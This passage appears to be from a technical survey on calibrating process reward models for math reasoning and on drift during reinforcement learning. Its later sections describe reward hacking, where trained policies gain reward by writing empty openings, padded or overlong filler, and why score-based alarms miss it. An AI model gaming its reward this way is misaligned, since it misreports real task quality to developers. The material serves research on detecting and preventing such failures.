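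The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and its outcome, which is 1 for a correct trace and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (r_i-y_i)^2$$

The four traces scored at 0.9 contribute 3 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.84, the next four contribute 1.16 and the last two 0.18. The total is 2.18, so the Brier score is 0.218.

A reward model can have a low ECE without being useful. A model that scored all ten traces 0.5 would have an ECE of zero, but its scores wouldn't distinguish between them. Its Brier score would be 0.25, which is worse than 0.218.

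For a partial solution, $y$ is a soft rollout label based on completions by the same writer. Sampling these completions adds noise, so with eight of them and a true success rate of 0.5, even a perfect PRM would have a Brier score of about 0.03.

### When a good ranking isn't enough

Suppose another reward model gives five correct traces 0.95 and five wrong ones 0.85. It ranks every correct trace above every wrong one, so best-of-N would always pick a correct trace if the sample contained one. But its ECE is 0.45 with bins of width 0.1, and its Brier score is 0.36.

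Other uses of the scores would produce errors. A filter that keeps everything above 0.8 would keep all ten traces. A stopping rule that accepts the first solution above 0.8 would accept the first one sampled, which is wrong half the time. Comparisons across questions, such as those Zou and colleagues use to select training traces, would also be distorted if the reward model overestimated success more on some questions than on others.

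Compute budgets are the most direct case. If each sample succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ independent samples all fail is $(1-p)^N$. To get at least one success with probability $C$, a developer needs

$$N \ge \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples, the rule that Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, use to set budgets. The average score in the example is 0.9, which gives $N=2$ for $C=0.99$. The true success rate is 0.5, so two samples include a correct one only 75% of the time, and the developer should have drawn seven.

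### An early test with translated summaries

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured calibration under shifts in the prompt and the response separately. They tested a reward model from the OpenAssistant project on pairs of English summaries in which people had preferred one. The model's confidence in its choice is a probability calculated from the difference between its two scores. They then translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

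| Prompt | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries reduced the reward model's accuracy far more than translating the prompts did. Both summaries in a pair were in the same language, so a simple bonus for English can't explain the drop. The model got worse at distinguishing good summaries from bad ones, and its confidence didn't fall enough to match.

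In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. With moderate scrambling of the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and calibration got worse. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell closer to accuracy, and calibration became better than on the original text. Better calibration does not imply better judgment, since a model that guesses at random with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. The translations behaved like text with about 15% of its words disturbed, a level at which the reward model was overconfident.

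Translation is somewhat like a style shift, because it changes the wording and keeps most of the content. But it is a much bigger change than moving from numbered steps to terse prose, and machine translation adds mistakes. The paper leaves style to future work.

### Six writers on two sets of problems

Park and colleagues studied PRMs for mathematics. Six models each wrote eight solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH and 60 from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Each model then completed each of its partial solutions eight times, to measure how often that partial solution led to a correct answer. The table compares these success rates with the scores of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, before and after a correction described below. "Solved" is the accuracy of the model that wrote the solutions, with a single sample.

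| Writer | MATH: solved | ECE | Corrected | AIME: solved | ECE | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 2.7% | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.16 | 0.14 | 9.3% | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 8.9% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (thinking) | 67.3% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 7.8% | 0.48 | 0.08 |
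| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (thinking) | 75.6% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 14.1% | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Most of the errors were overestimates of success. On MATH, errors were larger for weaker writers, as one would expect from a process reward model whose scores don't depend on which writer continues the reasoning. Errors were larger on AIME than on MATH for every writer except the weakest.

On AIME, the relation with writer strength reverses, with the strongest writer having the largest error and the weakest the smallest. Llama-3.2-1B almost never succeeds there, so its ECE of 0.24 is roughly the average score of its steps. The PRM evidently gave many of them low scores. A stronger writer's steps may look sound but still not lead to a correct answer, which would fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger writers make subtler mistakes.

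"Overestimation" is also a slightly misleading word for the Qwen PRM's scores, because its training labels mark whether steps are correct. The first line of an AIME solution can be correct even when the writer has a 1% chance of finishing the problem. A score of 0.99 then fits the line's correctness but far overstates the writer's chance of success, which is the estimate developers need when they set a budget.

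Qiao and colleagues tested unfamiliar problems and a weaker writer separately, and also measured overall error on problems with images. They trained a standard process reward model on success counts from InternVL2.5 models and tested it on 1,000 partial solutions by InternVL3-8B from each of four benchmarks. Its expected calibration error ranged from 0.15 on MathVista to 0.32 on MathVision and averaged 0.26. Overestimates accounted for 93% of the average squared error. The writer was a newer model from the family that supplied the labels, so a weaker writer is probably not the whole explanation for the overestimates.

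### Corrections that see only the score

The simplest corrections apply one fixed function to every score. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each score by a constant. Isotonic regression fits a function that never decreases, and histogram binning replaces each score with the success rate observed in its bin. All three need a calibration set of partial solutions with measured success rates.

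Temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5. If a PRM gives 0.8 to steps from which the writer succeeds 30% of the time, the corrected score stays above 0.5 at any temperature. The other two methods can learn to map 0.8 to 0.3, but they then apply that mapping to every step scored 0.8.

Park and colleagues found that these methods often helped with weak writers, whom the PRM overestimated fairly uniformly, but typically failed on AIME. Qiao and colleagues fitted all three to a writer's success rates on 20% of their training problems. The average ECE on the four benchmarks was between 0.28 and 0.30, no better than the 0.26 of their uncorrected PRM, which was trained on the full training set. They used the same writer for fitting and testing, so the change of problems was enough to make the fitted functions unhelpful.

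### Quantile regression and the sampling budget

Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned the PRM itself, in four steps:

1. The target writer solves 500 MATH training problems eight times each and finishes every partial solution eight times.
2. The PRM's single output becomes three, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate.
3. A small set of added weights learns to predict these quantiles.
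4. The 10% quantile, a cautious estimate, goes into the formula for the sampling budget.

For quantile level $\beta$, predicted value $\hat r$ and measured success rate $\tilde p$, the loss is

$$\beta\,\max(0,\tilde p-\hat r)+(1-\beta)\,\max(0,\hat r-\tilde p)$$

At $\beta=0.1$, the penalty for an overestimate is nine times the penalty for an underestimate of the same size. The best prediction is therefore one that the true rate falls below only 10% of the time.

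Each new writer requires a new set of about 640,000 completions. The 500 problems give 4,000 solutions per writer, the paper describes 20 steps per solution as typical, and each step needs eight completions.

The correction reduced the ECE for every writer on both sets of problems, as the table above shows. The AIME results look best, but a low ECE is easy to achieve when a writer solves very few problems. Llama-3.2-1B solves 0.4% of AIME problems, so a PRM that always predicted zero would have an ECE of about 0.004, the same as the corrected PRM. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, always predicting zero would give an ECE of roughly 0.14, and the corrected PRM did better, at 0.07. On MATH, the gains for the two Qwen writers were small.

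The sample budgets depend on the score that the PRM gives a question before the writer starts. The uncorrected PRM overestimated success so much that the budget was about one sample per MATH question out of a possible 64, which removed the benefit of best-of-N. With the correction, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached 85.7% on MATH using 31% of the samples, compared with 86.4% using all 64. Llama-3.2-1B reached 46.2% using 64% of the samples, compared with 47.6% using all of them. On AIME, the corrected budgets were at least 91% of the samples, so they saved few.

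The formula also assumes that the PRM always picks a correct solution if there is one. Park and colleagues prove a guarantee under this assumption, but it covers only cases from the same distribution as the calibration data, as does the bound by Song and colleagues.

They also adapted the budget during beam search, a form of guided generation that keeps several partial solutions at once. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, search with a fixed budget reached 70.2%, barely above the 67.3% of a single sample. One adaptive version reached 85.4% with 40% of the budget. It samples fewer continuations when the corrected score is high, so the PRM discards fewer of them. This would help if the PRM chooses badly among steps of a thinking trace, as Dontsov and colleagues found. Each search ran only once, but the adaptive version solved 76 more of the 500 problems than the fixed one.

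### Conditional optimal transport

Quantile regression has a separate output for each quantile, so the predicted 40% quantile can contradict the 30% quantile by falling below it. Users also can't request a quantile level that the model wasn't trained on.

Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, avoid both problems with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. For distributions on a line, the optimal map preserves order, so it sends each quantile of the first to the same quantile of the second. They trained two networks to learn such a map from PRM scores to success rates, with the PRM's internal activations as an extra input. The map is the slope of a convex function, and that slope never decreases, so the map's quantiles can't cross. The method leaves the PRM unchanged and needs the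 same data as quantile regression, plus the stored activations.

The budget rule then averages the chance of at least one success over the whole predicted distribution, which matters when the prediction is uncertain. If $p$ is known to be 0.5, four samples are enough for a 90% chance of at least one success. If $p$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, its mean is still 0.5, but reaching 90% takes 16 samples.

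For the Qwen PRM, the correction reduced the ECE by 70% on average on MATH and by 52% on AIME. The MATH figure includes problems from the training set, so the AIME figure is the better guide. Ma and colleagues also report that the correction brought larger improvements than quantile regression. However, their version of quantile regression only adds a linear output to fixed activations, so the comparison doesn't test the fine-tuning that Park's team used. On AIME, the two methods were nearly tied for the two thinking writers, with ECEs between 0.40 and 0.43.

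The same correction made Math-Shepherd's calibration worse. On AIME, its ECE rose from 0.22 to 0.55 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 0.22 to 0.54 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Ma and colleagues attribute such failures to unreliable scores from the base PRMs and to differences between the training and test problems.

The published errors for these two writers suggest why the correction made predictions worse after the shift from MATH to AIME. On MATH, Math-Shepherd mostly underestimated both writers, with overestimates making up only 31% and 37% of the squared error, so the correction raised their scores. On AIME, Math-Shepherd already overestimated them, and raising their scores made the overestimation much worse.

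### Learning how far to trust a score

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, start from the noise in rollout labels. A step with a true success rate of 0.5 will often give 6 or 10 successes out of 16, and a standard PRM treats the resulting 0.38 or 0.63 as exact. Their BetaPRM predicts a Beta distribution over the success rate, with a mean $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$. Training makes the observed count as probable as possible under this distribution. An extra penalty discourages high concentration where the mean disagrees with the count. The standard deviation is

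$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

If a reward model predicts a step's chance of success as a Beta distribution with mean 0.8 and concentration $\kappa$, the standard deviation is 0.18 when $\kappa=4$ and 0.04 when $\kappa=99$. The two steps get the same score, but the score with $\kappa=99$ deserves more trust.

BetaPRM needs success counts for its training data but nothing from the writer it will later score. On problems with images, it improved best-of-16 accuracy over a standard PRM by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the base model. Li and colleagues also used it to stop sampling once the leading solution was reliably ahead, and otherwise to continue from uncertain steps. This reduced token use by 17% to 34% and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2 points.

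When Qiao and colleagues retrained BetaPRM, its expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.29, slightly worse than the standard PRM's 0.26. The concentration of BetaPRM's predicted distribution describes how well the model can predict counts like those in its training data. If a different writer continues the reasoning, the distribution can be narrow but wrong, because it is still centered on the old writer's success rate.

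BayesianPRM, Qiao and colleagues' method, tries to handle unfamiliar problems and weaker writers together. It has 20 scoring heads on one shared model, each with a fixed random component so that their scores differ. A small network learns from held-out data how to weight the heads for a given partial solution. The method then multiplies each weight by $e^{-r/0.05}$, where $r$ is that head's score, to give lower-scoring heads more influence.

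That second step changes the score a lot only when the heads disagree, whether or not the new writer is weaker. With two equally trusted heads at 0.8 and 0.6, the lower one gets 98% of the weight, and the final score is 0.604. If the heads are at 0.80 and 0.78, the final score is 0.788. The step can't correct the score if all 20 heads overestimate a writer by the same amount.

On average, BayesianPRM reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.26 to 0.19 without any labels from the target writer, and improved best-of-16 accuracy from 55.0% to 56.5%. When the held-out data included the target writer's success rates, the ECE fell to 0.13, compared with 0.19 for quantile regression on the same data, so those labels evidently provided information that a general preference for low scores couldn't.

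### How much of the error is due to style

None of these studies changes only the style of a trace. The closest evidence comes from writers of similar strength who write in different styles.

On AIME, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes thinking traces, solves 7.8% of the problems, and the two Qwen2.5 models solve about 9%. The Qwen PRM's ECE was 0.48 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 0.35 and 0.40 for the Qwen2.5 models. The unfamiliar style therefore went with scores that were too high. A length limit may explain part of the difference, because these thinking models usually do better on AIME when allowed longer outputs, and a PRM can't predict that a promising trace will be cut off.

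On MATH, by contrast, Math-Shepherd mostly underestimated the thinking model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's chance of success and mostly overestimated Qwen2.5-7B's, although the two solve similar shares of the problems (75.6% and 79.9%). It may penalise the thinking style, or it may score mistakes low, as it should for an ordinary model, without allowing for a thinking model's ability to recover. The Qwen PRM overestimated both models, so PRMs do not always underrate thinking traces.

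Changing the model family affected calibration less. Qiao and colleagues repeated their main test with Qwen3-VL-8B, which solved 49.4% of the problems with one sample, compared with 51.8% for InternVL3-8B. The standard PRM's average ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.23, even though its training labels came from InternVL models. Its Brier score got worse, rising from 0.21 to 0.25. This pattern could arise because the PRM became less able to separate promising partial solutions from hopeless ones, or because Qwen3-VL-8B's success rates were more often close to 0 or 1.

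A direct test would be to rewrite a partial solution in another style, have the same model finish both versions many times, and compare the change in the PRM's score with the change in success rate. Measuring the success rate is necessary because style can also affect how well the model continues the solution. If the model is less likely to succeed from a terse start, a calibrated PRM should score that start lower.

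A correction fitted on one style may fail on another. Suppose that numbered solutions scored at 0.8 succeed 60% of the time and thinking traces scored at 0.8 succeed 30% of the time. A correction fitted on numbered solutions would map 0.8 to 0.6, which is twice the true rate for thinking traces. A correction fitted on an equal mix would map 0.8 to 0.45. The expected calibration error on the mix would then be zero, but the corrected score would be 0.15 too low for numbered solutions and 0.15 too high for thinking traces. Quantile regression and optimal transport use more than the score, so they could learn to treat the styles differently, but only from calibration data that include both.

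Correcting the scores with a single increasing function also does not change their order. If a wrong solution scores 0.7 and a correct one 0.6, the wrong one still ranks higher after the correction. Separate corrections for each style could reverse that order if the two solutions differ in style, but ranking solutions better within one style requires judging the mathematics better. In their best-of-N experiments, both Park's and Ma's teams used the corrected scores only to set the budget and chose the answer with the original scores.

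Park and colleagues describe ReasonEval as fairly well calibrated to begin with, but it did worse than a random choice when selecting among thinking traces. When it chose from 64 solutions to each MATH problem, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 62.8% and R1-Distill-Llama-8B's from 67.3% to 53.0%. For the four models that write ordinary solutions, the change in accuracy ranged from a 5-point loss to a 6-point gain. ReasonEval also checks steps for redundancy, so it may have given higher scores to traces with fewer rechecks, but the paper includes no test of this.

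## Drift while a model is trained on the score, and how to detect it

ReasonEval's scores led to bad choices among thinking traces, but best-of-N selection did not change the traces. Reinforcement learning uses the score to update the policy, the model that writes the traces. Each update makes high-scoring traces more likely, so the next batch contains more of whatever the reward model overrates. The result is drift, a growing gap between the score and true quality.

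Most of the runs below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of solutions to each problem and compares their rewards. A solution with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

and training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely. If the reward model underrates every solution in the group by the same amount, the error cancels. A bonus for a style that only some of the solutions have doesn't cancel, and training reinforces it.

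Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence. With penalty strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the odds of a style with bonus $b$ by $e^{b/\beta}$, if everything else about the solutions is equal. Suppose 2% of solutions start in that style, the bonus is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.05. The odds grow 55-fold, and the style's share rises to 53%. The KL divergence is only about 1.4 for a whole trace, roughly what best-of-10 selection produces. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns for this reason that monitoring the KL divergence can miss stylistic exploits that increase it only slightly.

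Errors that follow a pattern do much more damage in training than random ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one study, flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH by only about 4 points. In another, a checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger earned and how often the policy already produced it, so extra reward for a style should matter most when the policy already tends to write that way.

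### From Atari games to overoptimisation curves

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) gives an early example. Atari games keep their own score, so researchers can compare it with the score from a learned reward model. In this experiment, the researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The reward model's score kept rising while the agent's game score plummeted. When the reward model is frozen, nobody corrects the loopholes that the agent finds.

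Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the team used them to train smaller reward models, the proxies. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

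$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

for best-of-N and reinforcement learning, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. The team fitted this curve on up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

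Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty helped no more than stopping training early would have, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. They also calculated that if a proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimising the proxy would always raise the expected gold score, but by less than the proxy score rose. The measured gold scores fell, so the proxies' errors must have had more structure than that. One example would be a style bonus, if a policy could gain more proxy score from the style than it lost by neglecting the content.

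The constants don't carry over to PRMs for mathematics, because these proxies scored replies to general instructions and the gold standard was itself a model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. But the rise and fall has reappeared in newer work. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model was trained on medical questions against a scoring rubric. Its independent score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while its training score had climbed to 72%.

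### Two process reward models, two opposite styles

Tiwari and colleagues ran the experiment with PRMs. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using the PRM's score as the only reward. One run used Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM with the last-step rule, and the other used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM with the minimum rule.

The paper's summary reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but the two runs differed. With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, and accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps, and accuracy fell to zero.

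The policy trained on Skywork's scores also wrote elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning, while the one trained on Qwen's scores wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step". That sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score can be close to 1. A real attempt at an AIME problem by such a small model almost always contains a mistake, so the minimum rule gives it a low score. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of eventual success, so an empty opening presumably gets a low score from it, while a confident ending may get a high one.

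Resistance to direct attack was a poor guide here, since the Qwen PRM held up better than the small Skywork PRM in the paper's white-box tests.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares two PRMs with the same base model and data, one trained on the human labels in PRM800K and one trained without labels. Both eventually led to reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward without doing the task better. The human-labelled PRM did so much earlier, and its policy learned to write empty or nonsensical responses. The team then trained another PRM in the same supervised way, but on labels produced by the label-free PRM, and the empty responses disappeared. So the empty style seems to depend more here on the pattern of the labels than on the training method.

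### How much of the gain was style

Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of the gain in Skywork reward to style. They kept AIME 2025 problems out of training, then had a model reword solutions to them without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |

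Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, which is 43%.

The calculation lacks a control, because the paper doesn't report how rewording affects the scores of solutions by the untrained policy. If rewording lowers any solution's score a little, some of the 0.169 isn't due to training. In the static edits, rewording lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by 0.02 on average. If it also lowered the untrained policy's 0.246 by 0.02, the share due to training would be 0.149 out of 0.395, or 38%. The smaller PRM may well be more sensitive to rewording, so the correction could be larger.

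However, 43% is probably too low for style in the wider sense used here, which includes length and order. Tiwari and colleagues call the part of the gain that survives rewording the content component, but it can't be mostly better mathematics, since accuracy stayed near zero on the training problems. Rewording preserves the number of steps, their order and the overall plan of a solution, so a policy that learned to write more steps, or to end with a firm conclusion, would keep that part of its gain. The experiment shows more firmly that wording alone accounted for a good part of the gain, in one run with one PRM.

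The choice of policy and problems also made drift likely. If a policy solves a problem once in 50 attempts, a group of eight solutions contains a correct one only 15% of the time. In the other 85% of groups, the PRM can only rank wrong solutions, which can easily differ in style. An accuracy of 4% on AIME 2024 means about one correct answer.

### Larger policies and problems they can solve

Policies also drift on easier problems. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models on mathematics with combined PRM scores as the reward, and the PRM scores rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat. Gupta and Joshi list a later collapse for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems it could mostly solve at first.

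In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a larger policy, the 7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5, on 20,000 problems of mixed difficulty. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, provided the reward by grading the reasoning 0, 0.5 or 1. Accuracy on OlympiadBench rose to 44.0% over the first 300 steps. Then the solutions grew much longer without getting better. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward reached its maximum of 1.0. By the end, the policy was writing memorised filler unrelated to the question.

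This collapse is more worrying than the AIME one because the judge could see a reference solution and a team that stopped checking at step 300 would have thought the reward was fine. It is also evidence that drift isn't limited to PRMs that score each step. Tan and colleagues suggest that once an overlong wrong solution got some credit while the others in its group got none, its advantage was positive, so training produced more solutions like it.

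### Adding the final answer to the reward

Several 2026 runs combine a process score with a check of the final answer, which generally reduces the damage. The simplest combination multiplies the two, so a wrong answer earns nothing however good the reasoning looks. Tan and colleagues found that this prevented the collapse but barely improved on the answer check alone, peaking at 46.7% on OlympiadBench against 46.3%. Their own method calculates separate advantages from the answer check and the process score, and uses the process score only to compare correct solutions with each other. It peaked at 51.3% and beat the answer check alone in 28 of 30 comparisons across five model configurations.

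A policy can still drift under this rule, because an overrated style also gets a higher reward among correct solutions. But the style raises the reward only when the answer is right, so the likely result is padded solutions rather than wrong ones.

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, also apply the process score to wrong solutions. They used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM with Park's quantile correction and kept it frozen. Wrong solutions still averaged 0.558, so they subtract from each wrong solution's score the average for the wrong solutions in its group. In their example, a fluent but wrong solution scores 0.736 and the wrong solutions in its group average 0.643, so its bonus is only 0.093.

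| Reward for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 8 solutions per problem | MATH (500) | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 68.4% | 31.3% |
| Answer check plus raw PRM score | 67.8% | 30.8% |
| Answer check plus centred PRM score | 74.9% | 35.1% |

Adding the raw score was no better than leaving the PRM out, while adding the centred score helped. Removing the centring also made solutions longer on four of the six test sets, as one would expect if the policy were drifting toward a style the PRM overrates. However, the increases were mostly small, and solutions got slightly shorter on the other two sets. The benefit of the centred score was less consistent with a 7-billion-parameter policy. The run with the centred score reached 81.5% on MATH, compared with 77.3% for an answer-check run, but it scored lower on the AMC competition problems, at 57% compared with 66%.

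*VeriGate* takes a third approach and uses the PRM only when every solution in a group is wrong, because an answer check then gives the policy no learning signal. This happened for about 40% of MATH prompts even after an epoch of ordinary training, and for over 75% of prompts in a harder dataset. Average accuracy was about 20% higher than the baselines for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 12% higher for the 7-billion-parameter one, and the paper also reports less reward hacking.

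Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all the rewards in a group equally does not affect their method. The proof does not cover a style bonus that only some of the solutions get. Their reward could also favour length, because it credits each step with the sum of the PRM scores from that step onward. If one wrong solution has 5 steps and another has 10, all scored 0.5, the first step of the short one gets 2.5 and that of the long one gets 5. The average over all 15 steps is 2.3, so most of the long solution's steps have a positive advantage although the PRM scored them no higher. The answer check limits this whenever the group contains a correct solution.

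A process reward can change how a policy writes even when the reward doesn't come from a learned model. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and rewarded steps whose calculations matched the reference solution. Accuracy was 63.7%, compared with 53.8% when the reward checked the answer instead. But the solutions deviated from the reference length by 6.5 steps instead of 3.6, and in a sample of 45, only 22% had valid reasoning, compared with 40%. A mix of nine parts process reward to one part answer check produced 60% valid reasoning at 61.1% accuracy. The sample is small, but it suggests that accuracy alone can miss drift.

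No one measured how much of the score came from style in these runs before and after the answer check was added. With the check, accuracy clearly improved and training did not collapse, but there is only indirect evidence that style affected the score less.

### Alarms that look at the score

A developer can learn very little from a rising score alone, because real improvement raises it too. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that a trace is unlike the reward model's training data.

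LeVine and colleagues adapted one such measure, the energy score, to reward models. For two responses with scores $r_0$ and $r_1$, before any conversion to probabilities, it is

$$E=-\log\left(e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}\right)$$

A high energy score is supposed to indicate unfamiliar text. The test on the translated summaries described earlier measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. The energy score reached 72.8% when the summaries were in another language and 63.1% when only the prompts were. A threshold that caught 95% of the translated summaries would also have flagged 71% of the ordinary ones.

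The energy score would miss the styles that training encourages, which is a worse problem for detecting drift than false alarms. If both scores rise by 3, the energy falls by 3, so a policy that learns to write what the reward model overrates looks more familiar with every update. The energy score can still detect styles that the reward model underrates, such as that of an unusual human proof.

Shihab and colleagues tested three defences against the edits in *EST-PRM*, with Math-Shepherd as the PRM and 1,000 unedited traces for setting thresholds:

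- Conformal abstention compares the score of a trace with the scores of the unedited traces and flags it if it falls outside the normal range.
- The ensemble takes the lower of two scores, one from the PRM and one from a prompted language model. It flags an edited trace if that lower score is more than 10% above the PRM's score for the original.
- Length normalisation subtracts 0.02 from the score for each step, and flags an edited trace if the result is more than 10% above that of the original.

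| Defence | Restatements caught | Reorderings caught | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal abstention | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Ensemble | 19% | 34% | 5–6% | 0.72 |
| Length normalisation | 13% | 22% | 4–5% | 0.63 |

Conformal abstention caught almost nothing. Shihab and colleagues explain this by noting, correctly, that the edits don't push scores above the normal range. But their rule as written flags only unusually low scores, so it would have missed a very high one as well.

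Flagging unusually high scores instead would not have helped much. Suppose unedited traces have an average score of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.12, so an alarm for the top 5% goes off above about 0.90. An edit that raises a wrong trace from 0.50 to 0.68 does harm in best-of-N, but the new score is close to the average and well below the threshold. If edited and unedited traces have the same distribution of scores, any alarm based only on the score will flag the same share of both. Detecting the problem requires checking how scores relate to correctness.

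The ensemble's low detection rates understate how well it works, because it can flag a trace only if the PRM's own score rose by more than 10%. For Math-Shepherd, that happened to 22% of traces with restatements and 33% of reordered ones, close to the detection rates of 19% and 34%. Most of the missed traces had therefore gained little or nothing from the edit.

Length normalisation missed 78% of the reordered traces, as one would expect of a rule about length. Contrary to the paper's text, it missed even more of the restatements it was meant for, because four added steps lower the normalised score by 0.08, which makes a 10% rise less likely. The penalty helps correct a score by partly cancelling the unearned gain, but this leaves less of a rise to detect.

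The ensemble rule and length normalisation both compare an edited trace with its original. In this form, neither can detect drift during training, because a drifted policy's traces have no originals to compare against.

### Disagreement and internal signals

Reward models trained with different random seeds or data may score unfamiliar text differently, and the standard deviation of their scores is a simple measure of that difference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes ensembles of such models as a practical way to estimate uncertainty and limit overoptimisation. A cautious reward would then be the average score minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

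The method depends on the members making different mistakes. If three PRMs learned from the same labels and all give a padded, flawed solution about 0.9, their disagreement is close to zero and no alarm goes off. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language models, used as judges, were worth only about two independent votes. With $n$ judges whose errors all have correlation $\rho$, the usual formula for the number of effective votes is

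$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

so two effective votes out of nine correspond to a correlation of about 0.44.

Combining PRMs with different training should work better. The two in the Tiwari experiment led to such different styles that each might have scored low what the other rewarded. The Qwen PRM would probably find a mistake in an elaborate, flawed solution, and the Skywork PRM would probably give an empty one a low chance of success. Tiwari and colleagues suggest such combinations but didn't test one. Training a policy on both scores would also push it toward a style that both PRMs overrate.

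Other alarms use activations instead of scores. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model with a compressed internal representation $h$ and measures how far a response lies from the usual ones:

$$D^2=(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of $h$ for ordinary responses. If those are normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a threshold for outliers. The paper reports that a larger share of outliers goes with more severe reward hacking. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a small network to predict the output of a fixed one on typical responses. Its prediction error is high on unusual responses, and best-of-N then lowers their scores. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) looks inside the policy. In its example, a reward model had learned to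 overrate apologies, the policy came to apologise constantly, and its hidden states for such responses differed clearly from those for normal ones. That comparison involved only eight responses of each kind.

These measures can react to an overrated style, which the energy score can't. But they detect changes in the writing, and a policy's writing also changes when it is learning better mathematics, so they are best used to decide when to look more closely.

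Solution length is easier to track and serves the same purpose. In the *PAPO* run, solutions began to grow about 300 steps before the crash. In the Tiwari experiment with the Qwen PRM, they shrank to one sentence, so an alarm should watch for changes in both directions. A developer can also run the rewording test during training, by rewording a few hundred solutions from the starting policy and from the current one and comparing how much the score drops for each set. If the drop was 0.02 at the start and is now 0.15, the policy has come to depend on its wording for reward.

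### An audit with matched pairs

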